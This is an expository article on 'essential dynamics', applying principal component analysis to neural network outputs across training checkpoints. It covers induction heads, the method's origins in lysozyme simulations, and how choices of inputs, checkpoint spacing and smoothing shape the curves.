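# Essential dynamics: tracing neural network training through the principal components of model outputs

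## Checkpoints, model outputs and principal components

Essential dynamics, or trajectory PCA, is a method for studying how a system changes over time by plotting its path in a few dimensions. It began in the study of protein motion. Researchers who apply it to neural networks save copies of a network during training and record what each copy outputs on one fixed set of inputs. They then use principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each copy's thousands of outputs to two or three numbers. Each copy is plotted as a point, and joining the points in order makes a curve.

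*The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, February 2024) plots such curves for two small models and interprets some of the bends as boundaries between stages of development. If that interpretation is right, researchers could use the bends to find the moments worth examining in a training run without knowing beforehand what was about to change. But a curve can also bend for reasons unrelated to the network. The question is therefore whether the shape of a projected training curve shows when a model's development changes.

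### Training as a path

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training starts from random weights and repeats the same step many thousands of times. Each step takes a batch of examples, computes the loss (a number that measures how wrong the outputs are), and changes the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the loss. A network with three million weights can be represented as a single point in a space of three million dimensions, called weight space. Each step moves the point a little, so a training run is a path through that space.

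Studies of training rely on checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. Changes between two checkpoints cannot be recovered without running the training again, so spacing matters. *Pythia* (2023) is a suite of language models built for research on training, all trained on the same data in the same order. Each model comes with 154 checkpoints: the untrained network, ten from the first 512 steps, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Dahiya and Blondin needed finer spacing to date an early change in behaviour in *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), so they used a separately trained copy of a Pythia model with a checkpoint every 50 steps. Newer open families such as OLMo-3 also have public checkpoints, though *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) sampled only about twenty per model.

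One can follow training through a model's outputs as well as its weights. Running every checkpoint on the same inputs and stacking each checkpoint's outputs into one long list gives an output vector, which is a point in function space. The checkpoints trace a path through this space too, and it can differ considerably from the path through weight space. For example, swapping two attention heads in the same layer of a transformer, along with all their weights, makes the point in weight space jump but leaves the outputs exactly the same. Hoogland and colleagues applied PCA to the path in function space.

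### What a language model outputs

A language model takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose the vocabulary had only three words and the text so far were "the cat sat on the". Logits of 3 for "mat", 2 for "floor" and 0 for "moon" would give probabilities of about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 per cent. The loss on that token is the negative logarithm of the probability of the word that came next, so it would be 0.35 for "mat" and 3.35 for "moon". Adding the same amount to all three logits leaves the probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

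The two models that Hoogland and colleagues study are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. The parts that matter most here are the attention heads. At each position in the text, a head computes how much weight to put on each earlier position and brings information forward according to those weights. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a head at the final word might bring forward "Mary".

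In-context learning is improvement in a model's predictions that comes from the text in its context, with the weights fixed. For example, given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, a model may supply the fourth translation. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used a broader measure. Later tokens are easier to predict because the model has more context, so they compared the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. In their models with more than one layer, the gap was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) until about 2.5 billion tokens into training. It reached roughly 0.4 nats by 5 billion tokens and stayed there.

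Induction heads formed in the same window. An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared, the head raises the logit of "Dursley" at the next "Mrs". This normally takes two heads in different layers. The first marks each token with the token before it. The second, the induction head itself, uses those marks to find what followed the current token last time and copies it. Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads and little in-context learning in standard one-layer transformers. When they removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, nearly all of the in-context learning disappeared.

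For large models their evidence was mostly correlational, and later work complicates their account. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) followed seven Pythia models and found that induction heads appeared near step 1,000. A second type, function-vector heads, appeared only around step 16,000 and kept strengthening to the end of training. Accuracy on tasks posed through examples also kept rising long after the induction heads had levelled off.

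*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) reports that a simple equation based on batch size and context size predicts when induction heads form, regardless of model size. This fairly regular timing makes them a good test case, since a method for finding developmental boundaries should detect their formation.

### What an average loss leaves out

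Researchers usually monitor training by plotting the loss, averaged over a very large number of tokens. This curve shows only a small bump while induction heads are forming. Olsson and colleagues examined the loss on individual tokens in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* during the same period. The loss on the end of a repeated "Dursleys" fell sharply. The loss on "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" rose, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs" and the model now predicted it again.

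Dahiya and Blondin found a case with no bump in the loss. They gave Pythia models sentences like the one about Mary and John and checked which of the two names got the higher logit. At step 2,000 the 160-million-parameter model preferred the right name only 31.7 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent, and it later recovered to near-perfect accuracy. Meanwhile its loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text fell steadily, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. The drop in accuracy seems to occur because heads that copy the repeated name develop earlier than a head that suppresses it. When they transplanted the mature suppressing head into the early checkpoint, it recovered between 35 and 68 per cent of the eventual improvement, depending on the model.

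A loss curve can look smooth because it adds up many S-shaped drops that happen at different times, as Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) point out in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. They also showed that splitting the loss by example is not always enough to find these drops. In a small model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their loss curves separated the digit positions, but the skill of carrying a digit showed up only after they also split each loss change by direction of movement in weight space.

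Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, found the same arithmetic in more than 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a single token typically plateaus, drops over a short interval, and plateaus again at a lower level. They used the distribution of these drop times to reconstruct how fast the overall loss falls.

This last result is a good reason to study something richer than the loss, as essential dynamics does. But the drop times that Wang and colleagues measured follow a long, smooth distribution, with many tokens learned early and progressively fewer later on. Sudden learning of individual tokens therefore does not imply that the model as a whole passes through a handful of stages, which would need separate evidence.

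### The two test models

Hoogland and colleagues looked for such evidence in two transformers, both tiny by current standards. The first is a language model with two layers of eight attention heads each and 3,355,016 parameters. About three quarters of these are in the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into logits. The model has only attention layers, a design Olsson and colleagues had examined, so there was good reason to expect induction heads. It has a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens and processes up to 1,024 tokens at a time.

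The training text came from a filtered part of the Pile, a large public collection of English writing and code. Training ran for 50,000 steps of 100 sequences each, or roughly 5 billion tokens. It took about six hours on one processor. The team saved a checkpoint every 10 steps, for a total of 5,000, but most of the analysis used only every tenth checkpoint.

The second model has 51,717 parameters and does linear regression on numbers instead of processing text. For each sequence, the researchers draw a hidden list of four numbers, called the task. They then draw inputs, each also a list of four numbers, and compute each output by multiplying the input and task entry by entry, summing the results, and adding noise with variance 0.125. With the task (2, −1, 0, 1) and the input (1, 1, 3, 0), the output is 1 plus noise that is typically around 0.35 in size. The model receives the input-output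 pairs one after another in its context, up to eight inputs, and must predict the output for each new input from the pairs before it.

Each sequence has a new task, so the model can't store the answer in its weights. A model that ignores the context does best by always predicting zero, which gives an expected squared error of 4.125. An expected error below that shows in-context learning. The setting is useful because statisticians already know the best possible way to solve the problem, which provides an exact benchmark for the model's behaviour.

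The regression model trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 new sequences, and the essential dynamics analysis used 5,000 evenly spaced checkpoints. Its learning rate, which scales each update to the weights, rose over the first half of training and fell over the second, while the language model's stayed constant. A change of pace in the regression model's curve could therefore come from the learning rate schedule. The regression results also come from five runs with different random seeds, while the language model results come from a single run.

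### Principal component analysis

An output vector may hold thousands of numbers, too many dimensions for anyone to visualize a curve in, but there is some reason to hope that few of them matter. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the weights of a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task stay in a 19-dimensional subspace throughout training. In the paper's experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the emergence of an induction head. This result concerns weights in a special case. For a real training run, one has to find the important directions from the data, and PCA is the standard tool.

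For example, suppose four leaves have lengths and widths, in millimetres, of (13, 9), (7, 3), (11, 5) and (9, 7). The first step is to centre the data by subtracting the average leaf, (10, 6), from each, which leaves (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). When plotted, these points form a diamond around the origin, long along the upward diagonal and short across it. With more leaves, they would form a tilted, cigar-shaped cloud.

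The next step is to compute the covariance matrix, a table showing how much each measurement varies and how the two vary together. The variance of length is the average of its squared centred values, which is 5, and the variance of width is also 5. The covariance is the average of centred length times centred width, which is 4. It is positive because long leaves tend to be wide. So the matrix has 5s on its diagonal and 4s elsewhere.

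PCA then finds the direction along which the points spread out most. *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) shows that the variance along a direction a of length one is aᵀSa, where S is the covariance matrix, and that maximising this leads to the equation Sa = λa. A direction that satisfies the equation is an eigenvector of S, and its eigenvalue λ is the variance along it. For the leaves, the first principal component is the upward diagonal, with variance 9. The next must be at right angles to the first, which here leaves only the downward diagonal, with variance 1.

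The coordinate of a leaf along a component is its score. The first leaf scores 4.24 on the first component and 0 on the second. The first component accounts for 9 of the total variance of 10, so its explained variance is 90 per cent, and keeping only that coordinate would lose little. The first component measures size. The second explains the other 10 per cent and measures shape, since it separates narrow leaves from broad ones. Jolliffe and Cadima's example, with nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth, is similar. A size component explains 78.8 per cent of the variance and a shape component 16.7 per cent, so a two-dimensional plot of the teeth represents the nine-dimensional data very well.

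The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so whether a score rises or falls during training means nothing in itself, although a reversal from one to the other shows up whichever sign is chosen. PCA also ranks directions by variance alone. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, makes explicit the assumption that large variance marks what is interesting. A change that greatly affects what a model can do but alters few of its outputs may fall in a low-ranked component that nobody plots.

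Shlens illustrates PCA with a trajectory. Three cameras at odd angles film a ball bouncing back and forth on a spring. Each camera gives two coordinates, so every frame yields six numbers, and ten minutes of filming at 120 frames a second yields 72,000 such lists. The ball moves only along a line, and PCA recovers that line as the first component. Shuffling the frames would not change the components, because PCA does not use their order. The motion over time appears only when one plots the scores in sequence, where the first score repeatedly climbs, stops and falls back.

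Essential dynamics applies the same method to a neural network, with checkpoints in place of the frames and an output vector in place of the six numbers. Each turn in the spring's score marks a moment when the ball reversed direction, but a neural network has no corresponding physical motion to check the score against.

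## Essential dynamics of proteins and its transfer to neural networks

A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a compact shape. All its atoms jitter constantly, and larger parts of the molecule also swing, twist and open. Enzymes often depend on these larger movements, for instance to let in the molecule they act on. Chemists study them with molecular dynamics, a kind of simulation that repeatedly computes the forces on every atom and moves the atoms forward by a femtosecond or two (10⁻¹⁵ seconds each). This gives the atoms' positions at thousands of moments, but the jitter hides the larger movements. *Essential Dynamics of Proteins* (Amadei, Linssen and Berendsen, 1993) used PCA to separate the larger movements from the jitter.

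### The method on lysozyme

Their test case was lysozyme from hen egg white, an enzyme that breaks down bacterial cell walls. They analysed two simulations, one lasting a nanosecond in a vacuum and the other lasting 0.9 nanoseconds with 5,345 water molecules around the protein.

Each saved configuration is a vector x with three coordinates for every atom. Much of the analysis used only the alpha carbons, one per amino acid, which trace the protein's backbone. Lysozyme has 129 of them, so x has 387 entries. A second analysis of the simulation in water used all the atoms, so x had 3,792 entries.

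The first step is to remove the molecule's overall movement. A molecule that drifts or tumbles changes all its coordinates without changing shape, and this would obscure its internal motion. Amadei and colleagues therefore shifted every configuration to a common centre of mass and rotated it to fit the first configuration as closely as possible.

The next step is to compute the covariance matrix, C = ⟨(x − ⟨x⟩)(x − ⟨x⟩)ᵀ⟩, where angle brackets denote an average over time. This is the same calculation as for the four leaves, with 387 measurements instead of two. Each eigenvector is a pattern of collective motion, such as two lobes of the protein moving apart, and its eigenvalue is the average squared displacement along that pattern.

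In water, the first 20 of the 387 eigenvectors accounted for 90 per cent of the motion. With all atoms included, the first 35 of 3,792 eigenvectors, less than 1 per cent of them, accounted for the same share.

Along each of the remaining directions, the protein's position followed a narrow bell curve, as it would if a stiff spring held it in place. All the eigenvectors that departed from a bell curve were among the first ten. Amadei and colleagues therefore split the space into a small "essential" subspace and a large remainder of near-constraints, directions along which the protein barely moves. The eigenvectors of C separate the two automatically. If the protein can hardly move in some direction, its deviations in that direction are always close to zero, so multiplying C by that direction gives almost zero. The direction is then an eigenvector with an eigenvalue near zero.

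They also showed that if the near-constraints are stiff enough, one can approximately describe motion in the essential subspace without tracking the rest of the motion. This offered a way to simulate proteins with far fewer variables. In *An efficient method for sampling the essential subspace of proteins*, Amadei, Linssen and colleagues later forced a simulation to move along some of the essential coordinates so that it explored a wider range of shapes.

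The word "essential" also implied a link to what the protein does. In the water simulation, the first five eigenvectors described a large motion around the active site, where the enzyme's reaction takes place. Along the first, the two amino acids that carry out the reaction stayed rigid while the entrance to the cleft around them flexed, which may affect how molecules enter and leave. In the vacuum simulation, most of the motion was at one end of the chain, and the movement near the active site disappeared. PCA yields leading components in both cases, and the researchers could tell which were biologically relevant only because they already knew where lysozyme binds its target.

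### From neurons to language models

Protein researchers used several names for PCA. According to a review by Hayward (2023), essential dynamics is PCA under a name that reflects how much of a protein's motion occurs in a small subspace. Neuroscientists also applied PCA to trajectories, using the activity of many neurons at each moment instead of atomic coordinates. Briggman, Abarbanel and Kristan (2005), in *Optical Imaging of Neuronal Populations During Decision-Making*, recorded neurons in the leech nervous system during decisions between swimming and crawling.

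Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, cite that study as the source of the multi-trajectory version of PCA that they adapted for transformers. This version stacks the data from every recording in a single table and computes one set of components, so all recordings share the same axes and one can see where two paths separate. Running PCA on each recording separately would give each its own axes, and the plots would not be comparable. Protein researchers do this too. For example, *The Full Model of the pMHC-TCR-CD3 Complex* describes combining simulations of different systems to compare the shapes they take.

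Olsson and colleagues were the first to use trajectory PCA to study how structure develops in transformers, according to Hoogland and colleagues, who later named the method "essential dynamics" after its counterpart in protein research. Olsson and colleagues, who traced the idea to Erhan and colleagues' 2010 work on pre-training, picked one random token from each of 10,000 text passages and used the same tokens for every model. Each checkpoint's losses on those tokens formed one row in a table. Twelve small models, with one to six layers and 200 checkpoints each, gave 2,400 rows. A second table covered six larger models, from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, with only 14 or 15 checkpoints each. Olsson and colleagues projected each table onto its first two principal components and plotted the models' paths.

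The paths turned abruptly in the same window in which in-context learning improved and induction heads formed, except in the one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads in the standard design. In the small models the transition came between about 1 and 3 billion tokens, while the learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion. The schedule alone does not explain the turn, because the one-layer models had the same schedule and saw the same data in the same order, and their paths did not turn.

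Two further experiments support the connection with induction heads. Olsson and colleagues altered the attention mechanism so that a single layer could form these heads, and a one-layer model then went through the transition after all. They also compared the change in the 10,000 losses across the window with the effect of removing individual heads. Removing induction heads partly reversed this change.

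This is good evidence that a bend in a projected path can coincide with a real change in a model, but weaker evidence that one could find such a change from the bend alone. The researchers had already used the in-context learning score to locate the window.

The evidence is also weaker for the larger models, whose checkpoints came at steps 32, 64, 128 and so on, doubling each time. For the four smallest of the six, the checkpoints fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one is inside the window from 2.5 to 5 billion. Almost any path will look abrupt with checkpoints that far apart. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that matching changes in time is less convincing with so few points. With many more checkpoints of a small model, Hoogland and colleagues found a rounded bend where the earlier plots had shown a sharp point. They cite the 13-billion-parameter result as a sign that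 the method can scale. That result shows that the turn is visible in large models, but the checkpoints are too far apart to date it precisely.

### Equilibrium and one-way change

The protein method assumes that the molecule is in equilibrium, meaning that it keeps returning to the same shapes and spends a stable share of its time in each. The covariance matrix then describes a lasting property of the protein, and a longer simulation gives a better estimate of it. De Groot (1996) found that simulations of a few tenths of a nanosecond were too short to estimate the individual components reliably, although the subspace spanned by the components was reproducible. Lange and Grubmüller (2006) compared simulations of over 200 nanoseconds and concluded that a few nanoseconds should generally be enough for a stable essential subspace.

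Training is different because a learning network does not keep returning to its earlier states. If its outputs move in a straight line at constant speed, the variance along that line is the square of the distance covered, divided by 12, so doubling the length of the run quadruples the variance. Random noise of a fixed size around the line contributes the same variance regardless of the run's length. The first component will therefore increasingly reflect the drift as the run gets longer, and its explained variance depends partly on when the researcher stopped recording.

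The components can also change with the length of the recording. Suppose a network's outputs move one unit in direction A as it learns one skill, then one unit in a perpendicular direction B as it learns another. If the recording ends after the first skill, the first component is A and explains all the variance. If it covers both skills, with evenly spaced checkpoints, the first component is the diagonal halfway between A and B and explains 80 per cent of the variance. The second is the other diagonal and explains 20 per cent, so neither component corresponds to a single skill.

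The spacing of checkpoints has a similar effect. If three quarters of them come from the first half of the path, the first component lies 33 degrees from A instead of 45. Saving a protein's configuration more often during one part of an equilibrium simulation would not systematically shift the components in this way, because every part samples the same range of shapes.

*Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026) applies PCA to a transformer's weights at 51 checkpoints and recommends leaving out the centring step, arguing that centring removes the drift. That overstates the problem. Centring subtracts the same average vector from every checkpoint, which only moves the origin, so a straight path stays straight. The components then describe spread around the average checkpoint instead of displacement from the initial weights.

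The contrast with proteins is not absolute. In the original lysozyme study, some motions had not reached equilibrium by the end of the simulation, and all of them belonged to the first ten eigenvectors. The protein was therefore still partly drifting one way along its most "essential" directions.

Protein researchers can deal with this by running the simulation for longer or discarding the beginning. For example, *Modeling Signal Propagation Mechanisms and Ligand-Based Conformational Dynamics*, a study of a protein that helps other proteins fold, leaves out the first 5 nanoseconds when it computes the average structure. Researchers can also measure how closely the leading scores resemble cosine waves. Because random diffusion also produces such waves, *Can molecular dynamics simulations help in discriminating correct from erroneous protein 3D models?* uses this measure to judge how well a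 simulation has sampled the possible shapes.

The first two remedies don't carry over to training. Researchers can't discard the early, one-way part because it is what they want to study. Training for longer doesn't give a second sample of what has already happened. The nearest equivalent to a longer simulation is to train again from a different random start and check whether the same shape appears.

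Amadei and colleagues studied how a protein fluctuates around one folded shape, whereas a network in training goes from random outputs to useful ones. A protein that changes its fold may be a closer parallel. They warned that a major change of this kind could alter the essential subspace, and that unfolding would increase its number of dimensions.

### What "essential" can still mean

Essential dynamics loses some of its original meaning when applied to neural networks. In a protein at equilibrium, low variance in a direction indicates stiffness, meaning that forces pull the atoms back when they move that way. In a training run, it may only mean that nothing pushed the outputs in that direction during the recorded period. There is therefore no general reason to expect the leading components in training to evolve independently of the rest, as they approximately do in a protein with stiff near-constraints.

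A small number of components can also result from a small number of samples. Amadei and colleagues point out that when there are fewer configurations than coordinates, the number of non-zero eigenvalues is at most one less than the number of configurations. The table for the six larger language models had 89 rows and 10,000 columns, so 88 components would capture all of its variance, whatever the models had learned.

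A geometric property of PCA does carry over. Van Aalten (1998) describes essential dynamics as equivalent to a least-squares fit of the trajectory. The first component gives the straight line that minimizes the sum of squared distances to the recorded points, and the first two give the plane that does so. This holds for any set of points, whether they come from a molecule at equilibrium or a network that never returns to an earlier state. For a training run, the essential subspace is the best flat, low-dimensional approximation to the recorded path, which depends on the researcher's choice of inputs, checkpoints and stopping time.

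Such an approximation can still preserve a real change. In the example with two skills, the path turns a corner when the network moves from the first skill to the second. The projection shows this corner, which exists whichever axes one uses. The score on the second component also reverses direction there, but that reversal depends on the axes PCA produced. If one plots progress along A and B instead, neither coordinate reverses, since one rises and levels off while the other stays flat and then rises.

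## Turning model outputs into a trajectory

To turn saved checkpoints into a curve, a researcher must choose which inputs to use, which outputs to record, how to space the checkpoints and how much to smooth the result. These choices can move or remove a turning point, so they can affect conclusions about the network that are based on turning points.

### The trajectory matrix

The network's outputs at each checkpoint form one vector, with the same inputs and the same order of outputs every time. If the inputs changed between checkpoints, differences between them would look like changes in the network.

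The output vectors form the rows of the trajectory matrix X. With T checkpoints and s recorded outputs, X has T rows and s columns. Each row describes the network at one checkpoint, and each column gives the history of one output. (Hoogland and colleagues use the transpose, with checkpoints as columns.) Researchers can also stack the matrices from several runs vertically, or fill the rows with weights instead of outputs.

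The rest is ordinary PCA, which starts by centring each column. Hoogland and colleagues write the covariance matrix as the table multiplied by its own transpose. This product is proportional to the covariance only if the data are centred, a step that Carroll and colleagues state. Without centring, the first component could point from zero towards the average output, which doesn't describe change during training.

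A small example shows the whole calculation. Suppose a network gives one number for each of four inputs, and a researcher saves five checkpoints at times t = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, counting from the middle of the run. At time t the output vector is

t × (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 + (t² − 2)/2 × (1, 1, −1, −1)/2.

The first term raises all four outputs together as time passes. The second pushes the first two outputs one way and the last two the other way. This gives a matrix with five rows and four columns:

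| Time | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| −1 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every column already averages zero, so the data needs no centring. The covariance matrix is C = XᵀX/5. Each output has a variance of 0.675. Inputs 1 and 2 have identical columns, as do inputs 3 and 4, so the covariance within each pair is also 0.675. The covariance between an input from the first pair and one from the second is 0.325.

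Multiplying the vector (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 by C doubles it, since each row of C sums to 0.675 + 0.675 + 0.325 + 0.325 = 2. Multiplying (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 by C scales it by 0.675 + 0.675 − 0.325 − 0.325 = 0.7. Both vectors have unit length and C only rescales them, so they are the principal components, with variances of 2 and 0.7. The first explains 74 per cent of the total variance of 2.7 and the second explains the remaining 26 per cent, so two scores reproduce all four outputs exactly.

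To get a checkpoint's score on a component, one multiplies its row by the component, entry by entry, and adds the results. At t = 2 the first score is (1.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 2 and the second is (1.5 + 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5)/2 = 1. In general the scores are t and (t² − 2)/2. The first rises steadily from −2 to 2, while the second takes the values 1, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 1. Plotting the second against the first gives a parabola.

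The second score measures the gap between the outputs on inputs 1 and 2 and those on inputs 3 and 4. The score has a turning point at t = 0, but none of the four outputs turns there. The outputs on inputs 1 and 2 reach their lowest value at t = −1, and those on inputs 3 and 4 reach their highest at t = 1. A turning point in a PC score is a reversal in a weighted sum of outputs, so it need not coincide with a reversal in any individual output.

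### The two recipes

Hoogland and colleagues built the matrix differently for their two models. For the language model, they picked 10,000 tokens at random, each from a different sequence and position, and recorded one logit for each. Recording all 5,000 logits for each token would have given 50 million numbers per checkpoint.

For the regression model, the researchers used the same 1,024 sequences at every checkpoint and recorded all of the network's outputs. Each sequence enters the network as 16 tokens, eight for the regression inputs and eight for the regression outputs, and the network returns five numbers for every token. That makes 80 numbers per sequence and 81,920 per checkpoint.

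| | Language model | Regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 10,000 | 1,024 |
| Numbers recorded per sequence | 1 | 80 |
| Length of output vector | 10,000 | 81,920 |
| Explained variance of PCs 1, 2 and 3 | 0.56, 0.15, 0.07 | 0.65, 0.08, 0.05 |
| Reported smoothing widths | 50 to 160 | 15 to 60 |

The regression loss depends on only eight of the 80 numbers in the output vector, the predictions for the eight inputs. The other 72 still change during training because the network computes them from the same internal activations as the predictions.

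Of the 80 numbers, 64 probably measure the network's final activations quite directly. They come from weights in the final layer that feed only unscored outputs. These weights get no gradient from the loss, and the run used no weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights), so they should keep their random starting values throughout training. Each of the 64 numbers is then a fixed random mixture of the final activations. The regression curve therefore follows the model's internal representation as well as its predictions, and the explained variances don't separate the two. Carroll and colleagues avoided this in their later regression experiments by recording only the trained predictions, 16 for each of 512 sequences.

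Both recipes come from the February 2024 version of the paper, which used essential dynamics alongside the local learning coefficient, a measure of model complexity. A later version, retitled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), divides training into stages using only the local learning coefficient.

### Decomposing a wide matrix

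The regression model's covariance matrix would have 81,920 rows and columns, or about 6.7 billion entries. With only 5,000 checkpoints, it takes less computation to decompose XXᵀ, which compares checkpoints with each other and has 25 million entries, than XᵀX, which compares outputs with each other.

We can find the same components from either matrix. Suppose a is a unit vector with T entries for which XXᵀa = μa, with μ > 0. Multiplying both sides by Xᵀ gives XᵀX(Xᵀa) = μ(Xᵀa), so Xᵀa is an eigenvector of XᵀX with the same eigenvalue. Rescaled to length one, it is a principal component. The variance along it is μ/T, and the checkpoints' scores are √μ × a. In the four-input example, the non-zero eigenvalues of XXᵀ are 10 and 3.5, and dividing them by the five checkpoints recovers the variances of 2 and 0.7.

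Software usually computes the components and scores together using a singular value decomposition, which factors X into UΛVᵀ. The columns of V are the components, and UΛ contains the scores. Carroll and colleagues describe their calculation this way.

Each entry of the smaller matrix, XXᵀ, is the dot product of two checkpoints' centred output vectors, and the distances between pairs of checkpoints determine all these products. Different outputs with the same distances between checkpoints therefore give the same curve, apart from the arbitrary signs of the components.

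### Choosing the inputs

For inputs drawn at random from the training data, the squared distance between two checkpoints, divided by the number of inputs, is a sample average. This average stabilizes as the sample grows, so beyond some point extra inputs should change the curve very little. A researcher can check this by splitting the inputs in half and comparing the two curves.

The kinds of input included matter more. In a random sample, a skill counts in proportion to how often the text requires it. Suppose a language model learns a skill that raises 1 per cent of 10,000 recorded logits by 5 each. The output vector moves by √(100 × 5²) = 50 units. If all 10,000 logits rise by 1, it moves by 100 units. The rare skill therefore has less influence on the leading components than a slight general rise. A researcher could correct the imbalance by choosing inputs that require the skill, but would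 first have to suspect that the model has it.

### Logits, probabilities or losses

A general rise in the logits may not change the model's predictions, since softmax gives the same output when all the logits at one position shift by the same amount. Such a shift still moves an output vector made of raw logits. The 100 units in the example would be a large movement on the language model's plot, whose first axis spans roughly 400.

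Such shifts may be limited, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at any position sums to zero and so does not push them all up or down together. But the language model was trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the update to each weight separately, so the logits can still shift together. It is safer to subtract the average of all 5,000 logits at a position from the one recorded, which removes any common shift.

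Probabilities don't have this problem, but they understate changes near zero. If the probability of the right word rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the loss on that word falls by 2.3 nats, but the probability changes by only 0.009. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 is more than ten times as large, though it lowers the loss by only 0.18 nats. PCA on probabilities will therefore mostly pick up changes in words that already have a fairly high probability.

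Losses treat these two cases the opposite way, giving most weight to tokens the model at first predicts very badly. Olsson and colleagues used losses for the projections that preceded essential dynamics. Losses suit questions about when a model gets better at something. ICLR Blogposts' *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* describes an example from grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns a rule that works on new ones. The losses on validation examples that memorisation can't solve stay high at first. When they start to drop, the path in the PCA plot changes direction.

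But a loss discards information about how the model is wrong. In the regression task, a prediction that is 1 too high has the same squared error as one that is 1 too low. If a network switched from one to the other, it would not move in a space made of losses, even though its outputs would change by 2 on every such input. For a language model, the loss on a token depends only on the probability the model gave that token, so it misses any shift in probability among the other tokens. Recording one logit per position, as in the method of Hoogland and colleagues, also misses most of these shifts.

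Scale matters whichever quantity one records, because an output that varies ten times as widely as another contributes a hundred times as much variance. In the four-input example, multiplying the output on input 3 by ten raises its variance from 0.675 to 67.5, which is 97 per cent of the new total. The first component then consists almost entirely of that output, and its score has a turning point at t = 1. In the original example, the first score had no turning point and the second had one at t = 0, although the network's development was the same in both cases.

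The usual remedy is to divide each column by its standard deviation, so that every output has the same variance. But then an output that hardly changes except for random jitter counts as much as one that training changes greatly. Neither recipe includes this step, so the outputs that vary most have the most influence on both curves.

### Spacing the checkpoints

PCA gives every row of the matrix equal weight, so the spacing of checkpoints determines how much each part of training affects the result. Many networks change quickly at first and slowly later, and researchers often save storage by spacing checkpoints logarithmically, with many early and few late.

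The effect can be very large. With evenly spaced checkpoints, the first 1,000 of the regression model's 500,000 steps supply 10 of the 5,000 rows, or 0.2 per cent. If the same number of checkpoints were spaced logarithmically from step 100 to the end, about 27 per cent of them would fall in that period. If the outputs jump by a distance d at step 1,000 and are otherwise constant, the jump produces a variance of d² × p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of rows before it. That is 0.002d² with even spacing and about 0.2d² with logarithmic spacing, nearly a hundred times as much. The same jump could therefore produce the first component with logarithmic spacing but a component too small to plot with even spacing.

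Hoogland and colleagues spaced checkpoints evenly for the regression curve, which gives more weight to the long, slow later part of training. The local learning coefficient takes a lot of computation to estimate, so for that they used only 190 checkpoints from the same run, 100 spaced evenly and 90 logarithmically. Carroll and colleagues also combined even and logarithmic spacing. Training has no natural unit of time, so neither spacing is a neutral default. Researchers can weight the rows, for example in proportion to the number of steps each checkpoint represents, to choose which parts of training to emphasise independently of when they save checkpoints.

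Weighting the rows can't restore unrecorded parts of the path. Sparse checkpoints can make a rounded bend look sharp, as in the earlier plots by Olsson and colleagues. Hoogland and colleagues warn that logarithmic spacing carries the same risk if it leaves wide gaps around an important time. One can at least drop every second checkpoint and see whether the bends move.

### Smoothing the scores

The projected points jitter, partly because each training step uses a different random batch. Researchers want to study the curve's velocity and curvature, but these are calculated from differences between neighbouring points, where noise can easily exceed the underlying change. Hoogland and colleagues therefore smooth each score over time with a Gaussian kernel, which replaces every value with an average of nearby values, weighted by a bell curve. The bell curve's standard deviation sets the width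 of the smoothing. They call the smoothed curve the developmental trajectory.

They report widths that grow during training, from 50 at the start to 160 at step 30,000 for the language model, and from 15 in the first stage to 60 halfway through the second for the regression model. They don't give units, which greatly affect how much smoothing these widths produce. The regression checkpoints are 100 steps apart. If the width of 15 is in checkpoints, it equals 1,500 steps, which is longer than the first stage, which ends at step 1,000. If it is in steps, neighbouring checkpoints are more than six standard deviations apart and the smoothing has almost no effect.

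The filter width for the regression model seems more likely to be in checkpoints than in steps, because a filter that narrow in steps would have no effect, and few people would apply one. The Gaussian filter in SciPy, a standard Python library, measures width in list positions, which here would be checkpoints. By default it cuts the kernel off at four standard deviations, so a width of 15 would average over 121 checkpoints, spanning 12,000 steps.

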